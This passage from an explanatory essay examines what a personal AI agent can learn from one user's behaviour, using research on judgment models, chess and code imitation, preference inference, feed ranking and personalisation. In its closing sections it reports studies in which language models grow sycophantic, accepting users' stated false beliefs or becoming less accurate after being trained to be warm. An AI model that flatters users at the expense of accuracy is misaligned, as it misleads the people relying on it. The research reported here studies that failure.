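| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The numbers are average correlations with the true outcome. Random weights did about as well as weights learned from people, and equal weights did better every time. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and bad at combining them. If that holds for quoting, Mara's agent should learn from her which features of a job to look at, such as the number of pages and rounds of revisions. It could then estimate the hours from records of how long past jobs took, instead of imitating her quotes.

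Dawes knew of one published exception, in which people predicted better than the models of them. In that study, Libby had 43 bank loan officers predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. A copy's advantage over the person can therefore depend on how its developer represents the facts.

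All these studies rely on correlation, which measures whether higher predictions go with higher outcomes, so a constant shortfall does not affect it. If Mara quoted exactly ten hours too few for every job, her quotes would correlate perfectly with the hours needed. Dawes defends the measure because most important choices involve picking the best from a set, as a university does when it admits students. But Mara has to quote a specific number, and that number determines what she earns. The research on judges is good evidence that a copy can remove noise, but it provides little evidence about a shortfall like hers.

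### Chess models that outplay their teachers

A language model can benefit from the same effect. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games between people. Three models saw only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 and 1,500 respectively. At a temperature near zero, the first two played at a rating of about 1,500, well above anyone they had learned from, but the third did not surpass the players it had learned from.

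Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their setting, a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher unless its sampling temperature is lowered, because its expected score is an average of its teachers' scores. A low temperature acts as a majority vote. If weak players usually find a reasonable move and blunder in different ways, the reasonable move is the most likely, and the model always plays it. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

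The third model's failure shows that voting stops helping when players make the same mistakes, as stronger players tend to do. In the positions the researchers could compare, stronger players' moves varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a player rated 1,500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 isn't just a noisy version of one rated 2,000. They claim only that the models removed errors, and they offer no evidence that imitation can produce ideas that a human expert couldn't reach.

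They also proved that voting can work with a single teacher if the teacher knows the right answer and departs from it at random. This could apply to Mara's occasional typing mistakes or odd quotes, but not to her regular shortfall. The chess models learned from a great many players, so others could outvote one player's habitual mistake. A copy trained on Mara's record has only her past decisions to draw on.

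The base model might supply the missing votes, since it has learned from many people's writing. In the survey experiments, it pulled copies towards typical answers. But it can't pull Mara's mistakes towards the average without pulling her tastes there too. It would move the copy's prices for charities towards the usual price, and if most freelancers underquote, it wouldn't correct her quotes.

### When the context brings the mistakes back

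In research on computer code, imitation had the opposite effect. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, by giving it the beginning of a program to continue. Codex wrote worse code when that beginning contained subtle bugs than when it was clean, although it was capable of better.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that larger versions of Codex wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between code continued from clean beginnings and code continued from buggy ones grew. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, and a better imitator is better at recognising what kind of program it is continuing and matching its quality. Lowering the temperature would not fix this, because the most likely continuation of a buggy beginning may itself be buggy.

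Later models had similar problems. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) changed an operator, such as a plus to a minus, in the code that the model had to complete. One such change more than halved the success rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a small open model. None of the repairs they tried fully restored performance. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, by having them complete code at points where programmers had previously made mistakes. The models produced correct and buggy completions about equally often, and 44% of their bugs were identical to the programmers' original ones.

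These models are far behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date. Developers now also train coding models on whether their programs pass tests, so the models learn to do more than resemble past code. A copy of Mara has no such test for a quote or an email. Her agent may also put her old mistakes directly into the prompt. If it retrieves her five most similar past quotes before writing a new one, and all five are too low, the new quote is more likely to be too low as well.

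More information can therefore make a copy worse. Suppose all the spread in Mara's quotes for the 50-hour job comes from the time of day. She quotes 46 hours in the morning and 34 in the evening, equally often, so her average is still 40 and her standard deviation is still 6. A copy that doesn't know the time quotes 40 and has a squared error of 100. A copy that knows the time learns to quote as she does, with a squared error of 16 in the morning and 256 in the evening. Its average squared error is 136, the same as Mara's.

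Goldberg's equations improved on the psychologists partly because they had no information about who was tired. A language model with timestamps and the rest of the correspondence has plenty of such information, so it can predict and repeat what looked like noise. An angry reply may well be the most likely thing Mara would write to a rude client late at night, even if most of her mail is polite.

A developer can use this to help Mara by hiding the time from the agent, or by having it answer every request as if it were morning. With the figures above, that would cut the error to 16. But doing so assumes her morning quotes are better, which nobody can know from the quotes alone.

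### Why behaviour cannot separate mistakes from preferences

To correct a systematic error, the agent has to know that it is an error. One approach is to infer what a person wants from what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this cannot work without assumptions from outside the behaviour.

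They describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function, $R$, gives a value to each action in each situation and so represents what the person wants. The planner, $p$, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The result is the policy, $\pi$, a complete account of what the person does in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann then suppose that the agent already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so further observation would add nothing. Every reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces exactly this behaviour. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants. Mara's record is therefore compatible with her wanting money, wanting to be poor, or wanting nothing.

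The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the paper's main result is that this doesn't help. Three absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- Mara wants nothing and simply behaves as she does.
- Mara wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- Mara wants the opposite of everything she does and fails every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three explanations add almost nothing to that. A realistic explanation has to add much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it operates. Their example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay. A realistic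 explanation has to include details such as the effect seeming to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the agent found this explanation, reversing both the wants and the planner would give an equally simple one that fits the same behaviour.

The result depends on measuring programs in a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. They also point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A machine would need some of these too.

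Most people would dismiss the three absurd explanations of Mara at once. It is harder to choose between two ordinary ones. She may misjudge how long jobs take, or she may know perfectly well and choose to be cheap, perhaps because low prices keep her busy. If $m$ is the number of hours she overlooks and $d$ the number she knowingly gives away, then her average quote is

$$50 - m - d = 40$$

so $m + d = 10$. A thousand more quotes would measure the 10 more precisely but would not reveal how it divides. If Mara overlooks all ten hours, an agent that quotes 50 helps her. If she gives them away on purpose, it overrules her pricing and may lose her the job.

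In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers a system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and acts on them. He makes the problem as easy as possible by assuming unlimited computing power and a full description of what the user would do in any situation. The problem is still hard because the system has to act better than the person it learns from, which requires a model of that person's mistakes. Models are usually improved by making their predictions more accurate, but here that only produces a better imitation.

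### Building in a theory of mistakes

A common assumption is that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The probability of an action $a$ then depends on its value to the person, $U(a)$:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}$$

The higher $\beta$ is, the more reliably the person chooses what they value most. The formula works if mistakes are noise, but it treats whatever someone does most often as what they want most. Mara quotes 20 hours for the website job four times as often as 30, so an agent using this formula would conclude that she prefers to underquote.

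Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build specific failings into the model and infer them together with the person's preferences. Along with false beliefs, they consider hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $r$ that is $D$ days away feels worth

$$V = \frac{r}{1 + kD}$$

and $k$ measures impatience. This produces changes of mind. Suppose that sending an angry reply is worth 3 to Mara at once and keeping the client is worth 10 a month later, with $k$ at 0.1. At the moment of writing, the reply feels worth 3 and the client 2.5, so she sends it. Ten days earlier, the reply would have felt worth 1.5 and the client 2, and she would have decided against it. An agent that allows for discounting can conclude that she values the client and is impatient, where the simpler formula says that she prefers a quarrel.

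Other behaviour can support this reading. If Mara has set her mail program to hold late messages until morning, she seems to expect the temptation and want to resist it. The same problem arises in recommender systems when people watch things they had planned to avoid.

The method can only find failings that its designers included in the model. If impatience is the only one they included, the method may attribute Mara's underquotes to impatience to win the job, even if she actually underquotes because she forgets about revisions. The method also treats choices made in the heat of the moment as mistakes, and whether that is fair depends on which preferences should count.

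*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, assumes a different limitation. People plan only part of the way ahead, act, and then plan again. A system using this model can infer what someone was trying to do even when the plan fails. The model describes a person who runs out of time halfway through a job better than a model of occasional slips does. But the system also has to assume how people plan before it can tell a failed attempt at one goal from a successful attempt at another.

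### What would show whether Mara misjudges her hours

Mara's agent can look for evidence beyond her quotes. Each kind needs its own assumption before it counts for either explanation.

| Evidence | What would point to misjudgment | What one has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime logs | She starts other jobs after hour 40 and then has to move them | Her schedule shows what she expected, not what she hoped for |
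| Complaints | She tells friends that a job has eaten another weekend | She means it, and would not knowingly make the same trade again |
| Estimates with no price attached | She also says 40 hours when a colleague asks how long such a job takes | She estimates in the same way when no client is waiting |
| Her reaction to the overruns | She is surprised and raises her next quote | Her reaction reflects a settled view, not embarrassment or the way the agent asked |

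The job would take 50 hours under either explanation, so the logs help decide between them only if they also show how long Mara expected it to take. If she set aside 40 hours in her calendar and booked another client straight afterwards, she probably believed her own quote.

How much such evidence counts is again a matter of assumption. Suppose that the agent starts out thinking misjudgment and deliberate discounting equally likely. It also assumes that Mara would set aside only 40 hours in 90% of cases if she misjudged the job, but in 20% if she were giving hours away. Finding 40 hours in her calendar then raises the probability of misjudgment to

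$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

But people who give hours away might also set aside 40 and plan to do the rest in the evenings. If they do so in 70% of cases, the same calendar entry gives a probability of only 0.56. Both the 20% and the 70% come from somebody's view of how people plan their work, not from Mara's record.

Mara's reaction when she sees the overruns is probably the most useful evidence, since she may know why she quoted as she did. If she says that low quotes keep her clients loyal, the agent has learned something it could not get from eight years of quotes. She could still be wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people are partly blind to their own biases, and that what they say about their values can change with the order of the questions. So the agent should show her the quoted and actual hours for several jobs without suggesting an explanation,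 then check whether her next few quotes match what she said.

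## What do recommender systems show about learning from behaviour?

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user. On social media, it usually predicts what the user will do with each available post and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's system in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of behaviour, including whether the user would reply to a post or stay on it for at least two minutes. Companies call such behaviour engagement.

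A person's revealed preferences are what they seem to want, judging by what they do, and their stated preferences are what they say they want when asked. Feeds are the largest existing test of using revealed preferences as a guide to what people want. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) puts Facebook's users alone at 2.9 billion a month. Researchers can ask some users what they wanted to see and compare the answers with what the system showed them.

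A feed is a personalised agent, but like a copy, it learns from a record that leaves out most of what people regretted.

### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host has to decide whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else, and the host can't tell which from the amount eaten.

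Their model gives each user a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, allowing for the time the impulsive self is likely to waste. The user then sees one post after another. While the reflective self is still interested, a post is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. For every post, the user also gives up something else they could have been doing, which is worth $W$.

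Two probabilities determine how long the visit lasts. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability $q$. With probability $p$, the post tempts the impulsive self, which goes to the next post before the reflective self can decide whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

The visit therefore has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ posts on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. It then wants to leave, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each costs $W$ and gives nothing back. The expected length of the visit, $T$, and its net value to the reflective self, $S$, are

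$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If $S$ would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both are zero. Suppose that a post is worth 2 and costs 1:

| Feed | $q$ | $p$ | Posts per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
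| Very tempting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A company that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the very tempting feed from the one that stays interesting for longer. Both keep people for about 20 posts, but the tempting feed is worth 1 to the user and the other is worth 20. If the company keeps making its posts more tempting, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when feeds differ only in how tempting their posts are, the feed with the most engagement has a net value of exactly zero to the user.

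Some temptation can benefit the user, because tempting posts can also be better posts. If the value of a post rises from 2 to $2 + p$ as it becomes more tempting, with $q$ at 0.90, the user does best when $p$ is about 0.68. The visit then lasts 12 posts and is worth 14.7, more than a feed with no temptation would provide. Maximising engagement would push $p$ to 0.95, where visits last about 30 posts and are worth nothing.

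The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it fails because it observes $T$ and not $S$. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser add-on designed to help the user would have the same problem if it learned only from behaviour. Mara's agent would have it too. If she opens her mail after dinner to answer one client and ends up answering six, her record looks like that of someone who likes working in the evening.

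The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This assumption has to come from outside the behaviour, as it does in any inference about mistakes.

### How far ahead a user has to look

In principle, users can correct a feed by refusing the posts that tempt them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In his model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The system can recommend a tempting item, worth $r_a$ to the user, or a less tempting item with a higher value, $r_b$. It recommends whichever keeps users engaged longest.

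Suppose that most other users like the tempting items, so the system recommends those by default, and that one refusal is enough to show that this user is different. The user values each later recommendation at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before. Accepting the tempting items for good is worth $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing once gives nothing now but $r_b$ every time afterwards, which is worth $\gamma r_b/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only if $\gamma r_b > r_a$. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, roughly the number of recommendations the user looks ahead:

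$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the user has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead for refusing the tempting one to be worthwhile. If the tempting one is worth 9, the user has to look more than 10 recommendations ahead, because refusing it means giving up more now for a smaller gain later. Users who don't look that far ahead accept everything, and the system keeps recommending what tempts them.

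A button for showing disinterest helps, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. With items worth 10 and 8, a loss of 1 to the user for pressing the button, and tempting items that hold attention twice as long, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali's system already knows how each type of user behaves, so a real system would probably need more than one refusal. But the result shows the burden on users who can communicate only through behaviour. Mara would have to repeatedly turn down work she half wanted before an agent that only watched her learned that she wanted less of it.

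### What engagement ranking does to a feed

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking algorithm on 806 American users (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025). For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

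People choose whom to follow, so the most recent tweets from those accounts show what they would see from that choice alone. The differences between those tweets and the ones the algorithm selected, measured in standard deviations, show what the algorithm added.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
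| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But the study's participants said they wanted its selections only slightly more overall, and its political selections less. The study captured each feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for everyone.

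*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain how a system that learns from people can drift from what they want. The researchers studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. Each completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then labelled the values expressed in the posts on each person's feeds.

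Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, but the more a post conflicted with those values, the more likely X's algorithm was to promote it. The researchers' explanation, reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), is that people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm seems to have given replies extra weight, though they made up only 6.8% of interactions. Angry replies therefore brought people more of the posts that angered them. Members of the team report in Fast Company Middle East that the promoted posts were over four times as misaligned with Democrats' values as with Republicans', which they attribute to Democrats objecting more to the posts they reply to.

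The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the mismatch. But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that the part of the system that predicted replies had contributed most to the problem, according to 404 Media. X had recently made that part favour replies to friends' posts, and Bier said this had cut rage-inducing content by an order of magnitude. If he is right, most of the damage came from misreading one kind of behaviour, and X could repair it without asking anyone about their values.

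Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment published in *Nature* in May 2026. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed maximised engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users. The engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards.

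The redesigned feed showed people less outrage and toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users reported enjoying Bluesky more. In Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says the team made no top-down decisions about content and only evened out how much people heard from different users. That slightly understates the team's intervention, since the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear. Bluesky's users lean left. The engagement feed also did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

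A feed can also change the people it learns from. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. Moving to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram had found no political effects, so the effect may depend on the platform. Where a feed does change people, their later behaviour partly results from earlier recommendations, so it is weaker evidence of what they originally wanted.

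### Quick choices and slow ones

Agan and colleagues asked whether some behaviour is a better guide than other behaviour. They suspected that people's hurried choices show more of the biases they would reject on reflection, and that an algorithm trained on those choices would learn the biases.

In the first experiment, 981 people each chose four films from a list of 42. Every film came with a recommendation from a stranger whose name suggested a race and a gender, and the researchers assigned the names at random. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the name suggested someone like them, compared with a base rate of 17.8%. For unhurried participants the difference was 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

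The researchers then trained one recommender on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by people similar to the user 2.7 positions higher than other films, and the second ranked them about 1 position higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives less support. The preference for similar names was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 among the others, and neither result was significant. The recommender trained on hurried choices still had the larger bias, at 3.3 positions compared with 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, so it can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. But since the hurried participants were, if anything, slightly less biased, this experiment doesn't show that hurry caused the recommender's larger bias.

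Their audit of Facebook is more convincing. They recorded the first 60 posts in the News Feed of each of 662 American users and asked how much the user wanted to see each post from a friend or other individual. Among posts that people wanted equally, those from their own racial group appeared 1.19 positions higher. The researchers repeated this with 436 users for People You May Know, which suggests new friends, and detected no difference. In a separate survey, people said they thought more carefully about adding friends than about reacting to posts. The results were similar for religion among 200 users in India, where News Feed placed posts from a person's own religious group 1.11 positions higher.

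The two Facebook features differ in other ways too, so speed may not explain the whole gap. Still, in the American data, bias towards people's own racial group grew at each step. Posts from that group made up 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had reacted to or commented on.

Agan and colleagues suggest two corrections. A company could survey a small number of users, train a model to predict where stated preferences differ from behaviour, and use the predictions to adjust the ranking for everyone. It could also compare what people do quickly with what they do slowly, and extrapolate to what they would do with even more thought.

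To make the second correction, the agent needs to know how much hurrying increases Mara's error. She quotes 46 hours in the morning and 34 in the evening for a 50-hour job. Suppose that she takes her time in the morning and hurries in the evening. The agent can tell from the two quotes that hurrying lowers her estimate, but not how far to correct it. If hurrying makes her error four times as large, her errors are 4 and 16 hours, and the extrapolated figure is 50. If it only doubles her error, her errors are 12 and 24 hours, and the figure is 58.

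### Recommending what people would ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders that aimed for what people would ideally want to read. They had 898 people rate 52 news articles twice, once for how much they actually wanted to read each one and once for how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles.

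In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The recommendation matched their predicted actual preference, matched their predicted ideal preference, or was random. Participants chose whether to take the recommended article or a random one, but everyone then read the recommended article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed. Ratings below are out of 7.

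| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Felt the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

The ideal recommender favoured articles such as personal finance tips, while the other recommender favoured ones such as a celebrity paternity scandal. People liked the ideal recommendations less, but they thought they had gained more from them and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

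This experiment is the closest of these to what Mara might want from her agent, because each participant received what the models predicted that person would ideally want, not what the researchers thought was good for them. However, it measured only the effect of one article, immediately after reading. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance may also think they ought to feel better off afterwards. There was no follow-up months later, which could have shown whether readers had saved any money.

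A recommender that follows people's ideal preferences still faces a trade-off with how much they use it. A service can't help people as often if they open it less, and in this study 60% of people turned down the ideal recommendation when they had the choice.

### Re-ranking feeds by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what people said they wanted. For each participant, they kept the ten tweets that the person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had collected. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than Twitter's.

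Most of the improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards readers' allies, but about as much towards their opponents as before. A reader could easily mistake this for a calmer feed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they reduced hostility without giving people more content from their own side. But that rule came from the researchers, not from anything the participants had said.

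There may have been few civil tweets from opponents to include, since there were only 20 tweets to choose from and about half had been selected for engagement. The effect also seems to depend on the kind of group. Agan and colleagues found that stated preferences brought in more posts from people of other races and religions than News Feed did. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case asking them to reflect wouldn't change that preference.

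In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) gave people more general controls. A language model labelled each post on a person's X feed with the 19 values that Epstein's study used, and the system re-ranked the feed by the weight the person gave each value. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, people could generally tell the re-ranked feed from the original. They were less able to when they combined several values, though this decline eventually levelled off.

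The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.06 across 188 feeds. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of post pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. But the experiments tested whether people recognised their values in the feed, not whether the feed left them better off.

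Epstein also sees a danger in feeds that only match people's values, which he called "a very scary and dark reality" in an interview with 404 Media. His colleague Michael Bernstein, quoted in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, thinks feeds should neither reward confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. The equivalent for Mara would be an agent that took her stated wish for less conflict as a reason to filter out every client who complained, even though some of them might be right about the work.

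Stated preferences can also be inaccurate. People may give the answer that makes them look good, or answer carelessly after rating twenty tweets in a row. Agan and colleagues guarded against the first problem, since few people would admit to preferring posts from their own race. They didn't tell participants that the study was about race, and when they asked 50 of them to guess its purpose, nobody mentioned race. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep track of their answers across dozens of posts. This design makes the Facebook results more credible, but a personal agent usually can't hide the purpose of its questions. If it asks Mara whether she would like to charge charities the full price, she may say yes because it sounds businesslike.

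### When use is a fair sign of value

Behaviour is a better guide than these failures might suggest. Recommendations based on actual preferences beat random ones on every measure Khambatta and colleagues used, including whether people felt better off. Agan and colleagues found that News Feed tended to place posts higher when people said they wanted to see them. In Epstein's study, the accounts people chose to follow reflected their values, and the clearest conflict with those values appeared in replies.

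According to Kleinberg and colleagues, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no content is very likely to tempt users to keep scrolling and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose the probability of temptation never exceeds 5% and every kind of post is worth between 1.95 and 2.05. If the best possible feed would keep the user for ten posts, their formula limits the loss from maximising engagement to about 1.1, out of a total value of around 10.

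The second condition matters because engagement can be a misleading signal even when people aren't tempted. A long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question. Mara's agent could make a similar error if it treated a long exchange with a client as a sign that it was going well.

To find out where the conditions hold, a company can ask people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with visit length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The company can also ask how long people had meant to stay. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues would use them mainly to decide how much to trust the clicks.

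*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests observing behaviour over a longer period, so that an algorithm reflects less of what people want and more of what they think they should do. Mara's behaviour over one evening suggests that she likes to answer rude clients at once, but a year of observation might show that she apologises to most of them the next day.

### What carries over to a personal agent

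Mara's agent has no advertisers to please, which removes one reason to exploit her impulses. It also has better evidence than a feed does. X's system seems to have counted an angry reply as interest, but a language model can recognise the anger. It can find the apology Mara sent the next morning, or a note telling a friend why she had accepted a job. Mara can also tell her agent what she wants in one sentence, whereas Shirali's users have to signal it by refusing things.

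Training still has to use this evidence, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. The standard loss adds up a penalty for every token, so a 600-word quarrel counts for about as much as twelve 50-word messages that settled something pleasantly. The effect is similar to that of replies on X, though nobody chose to give quarrels extra weight. A developer could limit how much each message counts, or give less weight to messages that Mara later apologised for.

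The kind of decision also matters. Mara had time to think about her contracts and her list of regular clients, so they resemble the accounts that people choose to follow, while her late-night replies are closer to reactions in a feed. Timestamps and saved drafts can help the agent tell considered decisions from hurried ones, although Mara may also reply quickly because she knows the answer well. Agan's findings concern bias between groups of people, so they don't show that hurrying makes a freelancer's prices worse.

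Approving a draft can be as automatic as clicking on a post. If Mara's agent writes twenty replies and she taps "send" on each, its training data will soon be mostly its own writing, and her approvals will show only that she didn't object. After a year, a high approval rate could mean the agent has learned what she wants or she has stopped reading the drafts. A developer can keep the messages she wrote herself separate from those she only approved, and occasionally ask her to answer a client without seeing a draft.

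The feed experiments report averages across hundreds or thousands of people, and most of the effects are modest. The agent can't learn from them which of Mara's habits she would want to change. A company can show different feeds to different groups and compare the results, whereas Mara has only one business and each client receives only one reply. Her agent's mistakes also affect other people. A user can scroll past a bad recommendation, but a client who receives a quote that is too low will expect Mara to honour it.

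## What happens when a language model is fitted to one user's views?

A recommender system can only choose among existing posts, but a language model writes its own answers and can adjust them to the person asking. Models that have information about a user usually agree with that user more, including when the user is wrong. The size of this effect ranges from zero to very large, depending on the model, the kind of information and the question. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

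People often use "personalisation" for several different treatments, but an experiment on one doesn't show what the others would do. Suppose Mara believes a job takes 40 hours when it takes 50. She can state that opinion when she asks the model about the job. Her developer can also put a profile of her in the prompt, connect a memory system that retrieves her old conversations, or fine-tune the model, which changes how it answers before she has asked anything.

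### When the user states an opinion

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy, and told them in each prompt that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. When the prompt also included a description of the user, it fell by 15 points in philosophy and 16 in law.

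Most models accepted the wrong answer about equally often with and without the description. The clearest change was a decrease for Mistral Small 3.2, which accepted 68% of the wrong answers in law without the description and 57% with it.

The stated opinion therefore caused nearly all the harm. But each description gave the age, education, income and personality of a randomly invented person, and had no particular connection to the question. Profiles have had larger effects in studies where they were relevant to the user's question.

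### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested the effect of changing only a model's manner. They rewrote chatbots' replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the new replies and tested them on trivia, common falsehoods, medicine and conspiracy theories.

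The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average than those of the originals. The difference was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. When the user mentioned feeling sad, it was 11.9 points, compared with 6.8 on the same questions when the user shared nothing personal.

The *Nature* version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), puts the increase at 10 to 30 points. That range is higher than most of these averages, so it probably describes particular models and conditions.

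Fine-tuning itself did not cause the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for Llama-8B on one test, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

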